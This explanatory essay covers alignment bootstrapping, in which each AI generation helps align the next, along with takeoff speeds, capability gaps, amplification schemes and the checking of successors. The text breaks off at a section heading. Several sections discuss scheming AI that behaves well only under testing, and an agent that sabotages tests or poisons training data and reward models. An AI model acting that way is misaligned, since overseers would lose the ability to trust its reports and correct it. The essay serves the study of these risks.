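# Using AI to Align Its Successors: Slow Capability Growth Versus Fast Takeoff

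## What it means to use one AI to align the next

Alignment bootstrapping is a proposal for keeping advanced artificial intelligence safe. Companies build a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last, and under this proposal each system does much of the work of aligning its successor. Aligning a system means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. If AI becomes much more capable than the people who supervise it, they may no longer be able to tell whether a new system is safe. An AI nearly as capable as the new system might be able to help them.

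The proposal usually comes with the condition that capability must grow gradually. Researchers use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. The common view is that bootstrapping could work in a slow takeoff but would fail in a fast one, where AI systems improve themselves too quickly for anyone to keep up.

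### Neural networks, training and generations

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units (artificial neurons) and the connections between them. Each connection has a number for its strength. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them through trial and error. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives a simplified account of training. The system attempts a task, at first more or less at random. It then gets information about how well it did or what would have worked better, and training strengthens some connections and weakens others accordingly. After enough attempts, the system is good at the task. A chatbot first trains mostly on predicting the next piece of a text, and later training rewards the answers that human or automated raters prefer.

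Training gives a system skills without explaining how they work. The essay's example is AlphaZero, a chess program. Someone who opens its code to learn why it made a particular move will find a vast set of connection strengths, not a rule such as "control the center of the board". Researchers are working on ways to interpret those numbers directly, but developers still learn most of what they know about a system by watching what it does.

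A new generation comes out of a new round of training, usually with more computing power, better methods or both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, gives rough estimates of how fast these inputs improve. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". It attributes the gains in algorithms largely to the accumulation of many small changes and less to single breakthroughs, which is mildly good news for anyone who hopes for small steps between generations. The effect of a tenfold increase on capability is far less certain, and the report allows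 for linear growth, exponential growth or anything in between.

### Why a more capable system is hard to supervise

Training reinforces whatever the feedback rewards, so the result depends heavily on who or what supplies the feedback. The overseer is the person, AI system or mixed team that judges a system's work during training and checks its behavior afterwards. The system learns the overseer's mistakes. If developers are confused about a question, they will reward wrong answers to it, and the essay on Cold Takes points out that they may unintentionally train the system to deceive them.

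The problem grows as the system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument that no physicist can follow. The laboratory can build the machine to see whether it works, or it can refuse and give up every good idea that its staff can't check. Building it may be an acceptable gamble for an accelerator, but may not be for an AI system that could do irreversible damage.

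The AI in that example need not have bad aims. The harder case is scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A scheming system has a reason to behave well during tests, so good test results are weak evidence about it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references and must rely on an interview or work trial of their own design. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money. The child has very little chance of telling them apart, because the adults can work out what the child hopes to see.

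The essay also separates several ways in which a reassuring test can mislead:

- The cyclist Lance Armstrong looked clean for years because he hid his doping well, and a deceptive AI might look safe for the same reason.
- King Lear knew how his daughters treated him while he was king, which told him little about how they would treat him once he gave up the throne. An AI might likewise behave well only as long as people hold the power.
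- Weak systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones, as lab mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine.
- Nobody has any experience with AI far beyond human ability.

Bootstrapping helps with some of these problems more than others. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, tests on the old one are better evidence about the new one, and a capable AI overseer may catch deception that a person would miss. Bootstrapping helps less with the King Lear problem, because no one can fully test how a system will behave with power without giving it that power, even if the steps leading up to the handover are small.

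### One case: GPT-5 and GPT-6

Suppose that staff at the company OpenAI have studied their model GPT-5 closely and have good grounds to trust it. They now want to train its successor, GPT-6, which will write programs and arguments too long or too difficult for them to check line by line. GPT-5 is almost as capable as GPT-6, and the company can run thousands of copies of it.

So the staff have some of those copies grade GPT-6's answers during training or look for flaws in its arguments. Others search for situations in which GPT-6 misbehaves, or research better training methods. The staff then check GPT-5's findings, which should be easier than checking GPT-6 unaided, because it takes less skill to confirm a specific error than to find it in ten thousand lines of code. If GPT-6 passes, it helps to align GPT-7.

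After several generations, people might directly follow very little of the newest system's work. Their confidence in it would rest on a chain of judgments by earlier systems, and ultimately on the checks that people made themselves near the start. If any check in the chain misses a fault in a new system, that system carries the fault into its role as the next overseer.

### The argument in four premises

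Written out, the usual argument for pairing bootstrapping with slow growth goes like this:

1. Overseers can align and check a system that is only slightly more capable than they are.
2. Once they have aligned that system, it can help align a slightly more capable successor.
3. Slow growth keeps each capability gap small and leaves time to check each system.
4. Fast self-improvement removes the small gaps, the time, or both.

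The capability gap here is the difference between a new system and the system that helps to align and check it.

The argument resembles a proof by induction, in which one shows that a claim holds at the start and that each step carries it to the next. Let $c_n$ be the capability of generation $n$, and let $t_n$ be the time available for checking its successor. The hope is that there is some safe gap $g$ and some sufficient checking time $s$ for which the following holds:

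$$\text{if generation } n \text{ is aligned},\quad c_{n+1}-c_n \le g \quad\text{and}\quad t_n \ge s,\quad \text{then developers can align generation } n+1.$$

If people can align the first generation, and both conditions hold at every step, every later generation will be aligned too. The notation makes this look more precise than it is. Nobody knows the value of $g$ or $s$, and there is no agreed scale on which equal differences in capability are always equally difficult for the overseer. The safe gap might also shrink as systems get stronger. But the notation does show that gap and time are separate requirements, since AI could advance in small steps days apart or in large jumps years apart.

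The case for premise 1 is that a slightly weaker overseer can compensate. It can think for a long time about something that the stronger system did quickly, and it can consult other copies of itself. Judging work is also often easier than producing it. For example, people can follow proofs they could never have found. But on some tasks even experts approve wrong answers, and a small capability gap does not obviously help with those. The premise also requires the overseer to see the relevant information, because even a clever overseer can miss a fact that the other system has hidden.

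Premise 2 requires more than good intentions, because a well-meaning AI could still be bad at alignment research. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* identifies systems with deliberate limits as one source of hope. Examples include an AI that only imitates what a particular person would write, or one that can help with alignment research but knows too little about human psychology to manipulate anybody. Such systems might do huge amounts of research that applies to later systems without those limits. But the essay warns that the same AI might also do huge amounts of research on making AI more capable. Its usefulness for safety then depends on whether the leading developers use its labor for safety before they race to build more capable systems.

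*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes how the danger in premise 4 could arise. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and development. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help build better successors. GovAI warns that this could compress years of progress into months or less, with little or no human oversight of the research. In the OpenAI example, GPT-6 might produce GPT-7 while the staff were still studying GPT-6, leaving no time for checking. The faster pace would not necessarily make the gap between GPT-6 and GPT-7 larger.

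### Necessary or sufficient

The statement "bootstrapping works if takeoff is slow" can mean that slow growth is *necessary*, so bootstrapping fails without it, or that slow growth is *sufficient*, so bootstrapping succeeds with it. The first can be true without the second, just as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone doesn't start one.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that slow growth is sufficient for alignment to pass from one generation to the next, because it provides small gaps between generations and enough time. A critic could object that a system might scheme successfully from an early generation onwards, or that developers might have plenty of time but spend it on something else.

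The usual argument for necessity is incomplete. Under premise 4, fast self-improvement removes the small gaps and the time. It does not follow that bootstrapping fails, because premise 1 is only that a small gap makes alignment possible, not that a large gap makes it impossible. Establishing necessity requires a separate argument that nothing else could make bootstrapping work. AI systems might speed up alignment research as much as they speed up everything else, so that years of checking would fit into a few weeks. Some alignment methods might also keep working across a large gap. Nobody has shown that developers could rely on either possibility, but anyone claiming necessity has to rule out both.

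Whether slow growth is necessary or sufficient affects what companies and governments should do. If it is necessary but not sufficient, slowing down is worth major sacrifices, but most of the alignment work would remain. If it is sufficient but not necessary, a slow takeoff would be a safe route, but a fast one would not be hopeless. A weaker position is that slow growth is neither, but improves the odds. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is closer to this position. It argues that the hopes it describes look much better if AI projects move cautiously than if they race, and it expresses little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

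### From Good's machine to a practical question

The idea of AI that builds better AI goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints this passage and dates it to 1965.

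Good thought human survival depended on building this machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso implies that AI might help with its own control, but the idea is circular, because the machine gives trustworthy advice on control only if it is already docile. Bootstrapping tries to avoid this problem by starting with a machine weak enough for people to check. By the end of 2014 alignment researchers were describing a version of this, in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time oversees a slightly smarter one, which then oversees the next.

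The question has since become practical. GovAI cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems did about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an outside assessment by the nonprofit METR found that human researchers are still in control and use AI largely as a research assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can check only part of that finding.

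At least one developer is now trying to set the time between generations by policy. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. The model can still help with safety, security and alignment during those two weeks, so it can work on its successor's safety before its successor's capabilities. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the announcement, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work, and compares the embargo to a rules file for coding agents, which an agent can ignore.

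## Slow and fast growth: rate, jumps and time between generations

Some people who want a slow takeoff want the whole transition to take many years, while others want no new system to be far ahead of the last. Bootstrapping, or using each AI system to align its successor, depends on the capability gap between the two and the time available for checking. The usual definitions of takeoff measure neither directly.

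### Bostrom's durations and Christiano's test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by the calendar. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically more intelligent than people. A reading group's guide to that part of the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his three categories. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (A takeoff of two weeks has no category.)

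Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. His reasoning starts from an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because the achievement would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI itself would do more of the work. He used "crossover" for the point after which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. If recalcitrance stays low while effort grows, progress speeds up. The guide's author is not persuaded and considers one step especially controversial, the claim that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by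 itself or soon bring about the crossover.

In a 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on world economic output. According to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, takeoff is slow under this test if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano added a similar condition, that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

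Even a "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas at roughly the current rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. A takeoff that Christiano would classify as slow could easily be over in a few years, which Bostrom would classify as moderate. Bostrom also measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, which Christiano's test does not mention.

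Christiano looks at the economy because a worse version of a powerful technology is usually easier to build and usually comes first. If the worse version is already very useful, it should transform the economy before the powerful version exists. On this view, weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time people confronted the problems of advanced AI.

But the test can misclassify steady growth. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly and affect total output only near the end. Suppose AI accounts for 0.001% of world output, its contribution grows tenfold every year, and everything else grows by 3% a year. After four years, world output has risen by only about 23%, but soon afterwards it doubles within a single year. Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, although AI's contribution has grown at the same rate throughout.

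The opposite mismatch is possible too. Output could double over four years because businesses were still finding uses for old models, while the newest model in some laboratory was far more capable than any the staff had checked. Growth would be slow by Christiano's test, but bootstrapping could still fail. The test is a reasonable way to estimate how much warning society will get, but it is little help in measuring the capability gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

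### Speed, continuity and date of arrival

The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) It distinguishes between the date AGI arrives, the speed of takeoff afterwards, and continuity, meaning whether capability grows without large jumps.

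Capability growth can be fast and continuous, or slower with large jumps. Suppose one company finishes a new model every week, each scoring one point higher than the last on some index of capability. It gains 52 points in a year, one point at a time. A second company finishes nothing for two years, then produces a model that scores 30 points higher than its last one. Its growth averages only 15 points a year, but its staff have to deal with all 30 points at once. Either pattern could start in 2027 or in 2047.

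The essay argues that continuity helps bootstrapping even if takeoff is fairly fast, because GPT-5 is more likely to be able to align GPT-6 if there is no jump between them. That seems right, though the time between generations also matters. The first company has a good overseer for every model it builds, but only seven days to use each one.

Forecasters have for some time taken seriously the idea that growth could be both fast and continuous. In a report published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. His model simulated rising investment and increasing automation, and its median prediction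 was that the largest training run would grow by that factor in three years. (At the tenfold yearly increase estimated in *From AGI to ASI*, that growth would take four years.) This forecast doesn't require a jump, because effective compute passes through every level along the way.

The term "slow takeoff" hides the possibility that growth is both smooth and fast. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to using "slow" to mean "smooth", and suggests the pairs smooth and sharp, or soft and hard. A smooth takeoff may even arrive sooner, because developers can use partly capable systems to speed up work on the next ones. Without any useful systems before the final breakthrough, they must do all of the earlier work themselves.

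The date of arrival can also affect whether growth is continuous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many at the company prefer an early start followed by a slow takeoff. One reason is to avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could use for training but don't. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, companies could use all those chips at once, and the next model might be far ahead of the last. Altman suggests that using computing power as it becomes available could avoid such jumps and allow more time during takeoff, but leave less time before it.

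This argument is weaker than it looks, because a pause creates an overhang only if chip production continues, and a pause could cover chips as well. A commenter on the essay also objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed, though they can clearly make AI arrive earlier. A co-author agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. If the commenter is right, a company that hurries to get a slow takeoff may lose the early years and get a fast takeoff anyway.

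### Self-rewriting programs and trained networks

In the older picture of self-improvement, a program could read and rewrite its own code. It needs nothing from outside the computer, and each round takes only as long as writing and running some software. People who thought this way could imagine the entire process taking weeks or even hours.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that scientific and engineering projects do not work on timescales of hours or days. This objection is inconclusive against self-rewriting programs, because that scenario assumes the engineer is a much faster machine. The objection is stronger when the AI is a neural network, because a network's abilities lie in its connection strengths. To get a substantially better successor, the AI would ordinarily have to train one, which takes data, many chips and a training run that may last for months. Even if the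 AI thought of the ideal training method in a second, it would still have to wait for the run to finish, and if it needed more chips, it would also have to wait for factories to make them.

Long training runs guarantee time between generations, which led many people to expect gradual growth through trained networks. But they don't guarantee a small capability gap, because a six-month run could end in a modest improvement or an enormous one. The case for small gaps rests on separate observations, such as the one in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms come mostly from many small changes. Companies also have reasons to finish and sell intermediate models, which would make the gaps smaller, though nothing obliges them to.

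### Growth across many firms

Growth can also be gradual because many people and firms share in it. The economist Robin Hanson took this view in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008. Their blog posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute in which Yudkowsky expected a very fast transition, while Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies. Better steam engines helped mines supply more coal and iron, which engineers used to build better engines. No single workshop outgrew the rest of the economy, because each depended on improvements made elsewhere.

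Hanson also asked why the argument for an explosion would not apply to other tools that help people build better tools. His example was computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's proposal to use computers to create a rapidly self-improving set of tools. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which appears in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about how much of a project's own work its products can do.

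*Superintelligence 6* considers a case in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is far too weak to produce an explosion. If Google's products did almost all of its employees' work, the same improvement would make the company nearly 10% more productive.

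By the same crude arithmetic, if AI did a quarter of a company's research, making the AI 10% better would add about 2.5% to that research, 50 times the effect in the search example. This ignores time spent waiting for chips and experiments. Hanson's comparison with ordinary tools therefore weakens as AI does a larger share of the work.

Hanson expected the first advanced AIs to be human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, so that part of his forecast now looks less likely. But his economic argument does not depend on brain copying. Christiano later revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

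Growth spread across many firms and growth through neural networks are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. One company could train neural networks in secret and leave everyone else behind, or thousands of companies could exchange self-rewriting programs and all improve very quickly. Hanson's picture mainly limits how far one project gets ahead of its rivals. GPT-6 could still be far ahead of GPT-5, since the whole industry could be taking large steps. More competitors can also make it harder for a company to take time to check its models. If it spends an extra six months testing a new one, three others may overtake it.

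### Loops shorter than a training run

Training a new model from scratch is only one of the ways in which AI can improve AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six. An AI could:

- develop new tools and processes for making faster chips;
- design better chips for existing manufacturing processes;
- make pretraining, the long first stage of training, more efficient, so that the next model arrives sooner;
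- change pretraining so that the next model is more capable;
- fine-tune its own weights, which means adjusting its connection strengths with some further training;
- modify its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and ways to store information.

Ord calls the duration of one round of any such loop its "generation time", even if the loop has no clearly separate generations, and proves a theorem about how this duration limits explosive growth. Generation times vary widely. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades, while designing better pretraining takes months and designing a better harness may take seconds.

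A model that fine-tunes its weights or changes its harness is still a neural network, so "trained networks improve gradually" cannot be a general rule. The harness is a particular problem for the rule because it is ordinary code. An AI that rewrites its own harness is doing something very close to what the older picture described, even if it needed a long training run before it could do so.

Ord replies that the shortest loops probably run out of improvements quickly. The harness, which is the software around a model, is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A fixed model that repeatedly redesigns its harness may find some better arrangements, but Ord thinks it very unlikely to keep improving without limit. An AI might also shorten the training of its successors, but each loop probably has some minimum duration. This is plausible, though Ord gives no measurements of how much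 a harness loop can gain before it levels off.

A loop can also cause trouble even if it levels off. Suppose each change to a harness takes ten minutes and adds a tenth of a point on the capability index, and improvement stops after 40 changes. The loop ends in less than seven hours, well short of an explosion. But staff who approved the system in the evening return to one that is four points more capable, and their test results apply only to the earlier version. If they test only after full training runs, they will miss the change. For the purposes of bootstrapping, it therefore makes sense to count a substantially improved harness or a newly fine-tuned model as a successor, even without a new version number.

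### The capability gap as rate times time

If capability grows steadily and each system oversees its direct successor, then:

$$\text{capability gap} = \text{rate of growth} \times \text{generation time}$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. If scores on such an index rise 15 points a year and each generation takes six months, each system scores 7.5 points higher than its overseer. If growth doubles to 30 points a year and generations still take six months, the gap doubles to 15 points. If generation time also halves, the gap returns to 7.5 points, but developers have at most three months to check each system instead of six.

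Ord ends with a more extreme case, in which AI speeds up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade's worth of ordinary progress. Ord considers this dangerous even without any further acceleration. In the example, growth rises from 15 to 150 points a year. What happens to the gap depends on whether the generations speed up as well:

| Growth per year | Generation time | Capability gap | Most time available for checking |
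|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6 months | 7.5 points | 6 months |
| 30 points | 6 months | 15 points | 6 months |
| 30 points | 3 months | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| 150 points | 6 months | 75 points | 6 months |
| 150 points | 18 days | 7.5 points | 18 days |

Growth rate alone does not distinguish the last two rows. Ord makes a similar point about doubling time, the time it takes for capability to double. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but the second loop takes larger, less frequent steps. Judging whether bootstrapping is feasible therefore requires knowing the generation time as well as the growth rate. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation time.

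Generations must be short enough to keep the capability gap manageable and long enough for overseers to check each system. Suppose overseers can handle a gap of up to 8 points, checking a system takes two months, and half of each generation is spent building the successor, which leaves the other half for checking. Each generation must then last at least four months. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the gap reaches 8 points after about 6.4 months, so any generation time between four and 6.4 months works. At 30 points a year, the gap reaches 8 points after 3.2 months, which is less than the four-month minimum, so no generation time works.

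In the notation of the four-premise argument, let $g$ be the largest safe gap and $s$ the time that checking requires. Let $r$ be the rate of growth, $T$ the generation time, and $f$ the fraction of each generation available for checking. The two requirements are:

$$\frac{s}{f} \le T \le \frac{g}{r}, \qquad \text{which is possible only if} \qquad r \le \frac{fg}{s}.$$

With the invented numbers above, then, oversight can keep up with growth of at most 24 points a year. If AI overseers could do the same checks in one month instead of two, the limit would rise to 48 points a year, and growth at 30 would become manageable again. Oversight methods that worked across a larger gap would also raise the limit. A pause in capability research between generations would instead add time for checking without widening the gap, provided that the research really stops.

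Having too little time to check each generation can also widen the gap between the newest system and the most capable trusted one. Suppose growth is 30 points a year and a new generation arrives every three months, but a proper check takes six months. The company uses GPT-5 to check GPT-6 and keeps building. By the time it has cleared GPT-6, it has built GPT-7 and GPT-8. GPT-6 is now the most capable system that anyone has reason to trust, and GPT-8 is 15 points ahead of it. Consecutive systems are still only 7.5 points apart, so a graph of the company's progress would look as continuous as before.

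Capability has no agreed scale, so a developer who keeps every gap at 7.5 points on one scale may be letting the gaps grow on another. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, face a similar difficulty with a broader quantity, the "capability-control gap" between what AI can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to control it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. They also point out that a widening gap may still leave an adequate safety margin, and that a gap can stay constant at an unsafe level. Likewise, keeping every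 step at 7.5 points does not help if overseers can handle only five.

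## How each generation would help align its successor

A round of bootstrapping begins with a system that its developers trust and ends with a decision about whether to trust the next one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models this as a numbered sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent $N$ work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent $N+1$, and the agents do more of the research as $N$ grows. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, given the evidence so far. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that among many systems given a 95% probability, about 95% are not scheming. Developers will never have enough generations to check calibration by counting, so they have to judge the estimate by the evidence behind it.

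### One round, step by step

In the running example, OpenAI's staff want GPT-5 to help align GPT-6, so they need reason to trust GPT-5. Only people can judge whether to trust the first system in the chain, but systems they have already cleared can help them judge later ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a manager's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has other evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything.

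The staff can get some of the other evidence they need about GPT-5 by watching it in many situations, and some by studying its internal workings. It would be a bad sign if GPT-5 behaved worse whenever it had no reason to suspect a test. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists reasons besides faked good behavior why behavioral tests can badly mislead. The model may simply act differently because it notices the test. Someone may have tampered with its training data, or may later feed it inputs that hijack it.

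Once the staff trust GPT-5, it proposes ways to train GPT-6 and runs experiments on them. Developers have already tried a small version of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten known kinds of misbehavior. If the staff were wrong to trust GPT-5, it could do the most damage at this stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a misaligned agent could slow down research on misalignment, or poison the training data or the model that assigns rewards. To catch this, the staff could rerun a random sample of GPT-5's experiments, or plant errors in its data and see whether it reports them.

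People also have to check GPT-5's research before they use it, and they can use other AI systems to help. Two copies of GPT-5 could argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, or the staff could split a long argument into pieces small enough to check separately. Carlsmith doubts such methods would let a crowd of untrained online workers evaluate new research in string theory. But he is more hopeful about evaluating research at the level of top human experts, which is all the first automated researchers would need to produce.

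GPT-6's training then uses whatever methods passed these checks. GPT-5 does most of the grading because there are too many answers for people to read, but the staff also grade a sample. If the grades GPT-5 gives keep rising while the staff's grades stay flat, GPT-6 is probably learning to get higher grades from GPT-5 without giving better answers. The staff should also save and test partly trained versions of GPT-6. Redwood Research points out that misalignment could appear during training and disappear by the end, so GPT-6 needs secure containment before it is finished.

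Testing the finished GPT-6 is harder than it sounds, because GPT-5 helps to design and run the tests. A misaligned GPT-5 could sabotage them and leave the staff unaware of any problem. One precaution, which appears in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), is to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether the tests catch them. Suppose the staff start out thinking that there is a 20% chance GPT-6 is scheming, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 12 of 20 deliberately misaligned models, then a clean result for GPT-6 lowers the chance of scheming to about 9%:

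$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.09.$$

If the tests catch 19 of the 20 schemers the staff made, a clean result lowers the chance that the tested model is a schemer to about 1%. This assumes that real schemers are as easy to catch as the ones the staff made, which may be too optimistic.

Finally, the company's leaders decide what GPT-6 may do. They might refuse to use it for research, give it only tasks that people can check, or let it take over GPT-5's role. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and scientifically sound. Monitoring might catch a bad decision in time before that point, but after a hand-off to a scheming system, people might discover the mistake only when they could no longer stop the system.

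### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's version of bootstrapping makes the successor out of the trusted system itself. A person works with many copies of the current model, and together they solve problems that neither the person nor a single copy could solve. Developers then train a new model to imitate the team's answers. *Amplification* means getting better work out of a model by combining copies of it, and *distillation* means training one fast model to reproduce the result. With $H$ for the person and $A$ for the current model, the loop is:

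```
A ← a model that imitates H
repeat:
    team ← H working with many copies of A      (amplification)
    A ← a new model that imitates the team      (distillation)
```

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determine who won, but nothing comparable determines whether a personal assistant has done a good job, so the person has to supply the standard by deciding how to divide up the work and combine the results. For example, the person might have one copy schedule a client's meetings and another balance the client's budget, then put together a plan for the week.

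The imitated team can grow very quickly. A commenter on the post imagines starting with a useless model and forming each team from one person and two copies of the current model. The first new model imitates one person, the second a team of three, and the third a team of seven. After $n$ rounds, the model imitates $2^n-1$ people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. However, a thousand people may not be much better than ten at a given problem, and the imitation won't be perfect.

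*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea on five small mathematical tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64 and must work out where a number ends up after as many as 64 applications of the rule. A model that can handle 32 applications can handle 64 by doing it twice, so its answers to easier questions can help train it on harder ones. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. But a fixed program split up the questions in place of a human, so the experiment does not show whether people can split up messy real-world problems in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

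The scheme is unusual in that the new model learns under an overseer more capable than itself, a team of older models and a person. No weaker system has to judge a stronger one, provided that the team really is more capable than its individual members.

The guest post lists the other requirements. Distillation must produce a model that behaves as the team would, without picking up new aims, and a team of aligned models must not become misaligned through the way its members work together. At least some people must be able to keep improving on their models' work without reaching a ceiling. The commenter who worked out the team sizes thought the scheme is safe if the new model only imitates the team but unsafe if it tries to maximize a score from the team. A model that maximizes a score may find ways to get a high score for bad work. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiment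 but expected many important applications to use rewards.

### Leike's minimal viable product

In 2022, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system that is just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It doesn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it can work faster than they do and a company can run many copies. It also doesn't have to be perfectly aligned or have access to the open internet. Unlike Christiano, Leike doesn't specify how to train the successor and leaves that for the automated researchers to work out.

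Leike's proposal depends heavily on people being able to recognize good alignment research. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter gave a hypothetical example in which $2^{200}$ possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, but only $2^{100}$ of them would be correct. A system that picked a promising-looking proposal at random would almost never be right (probability $2^{-100}$), so the system must also have some tendency to produce correct proposals. Someone replied to a similar argument that most of the persuasive proposals a human could write are wrong too, yet human researchers do make progress. The critic answered that people can see how they reached their own conclusions, so they can trust the process as well as the result.

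Leike pointed out in the same discussion that reviewers can reject many good proposals, since the system can always write more, but must avoid accepting bad ones. Suppose GPT-5 writes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are good. If reviewers reject 90% of the good ones and accept 2% of the bad ones, they approve five good proposals and 19 bad ones. For most of the approved proposals to be good, reviewers could accept at most four of the 950 bad ones, or about 0.4%. Leike doubted that people could be this strict by themselves, but he was fairly optimistic about people with AI help.

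Christiano said Leike's approach was a significant part of why he was optimistic, but described several ways it could fail. AI systems might become dangerous before they become good at alignment research. They might also be hard to train for the job if nobody can tell what progress looks like. And some research has to happen in sequence, so a million extra researchers might not finish it much sooner, and time would still matter even if AI labor were almost free.

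### OpenAI's superalignment team

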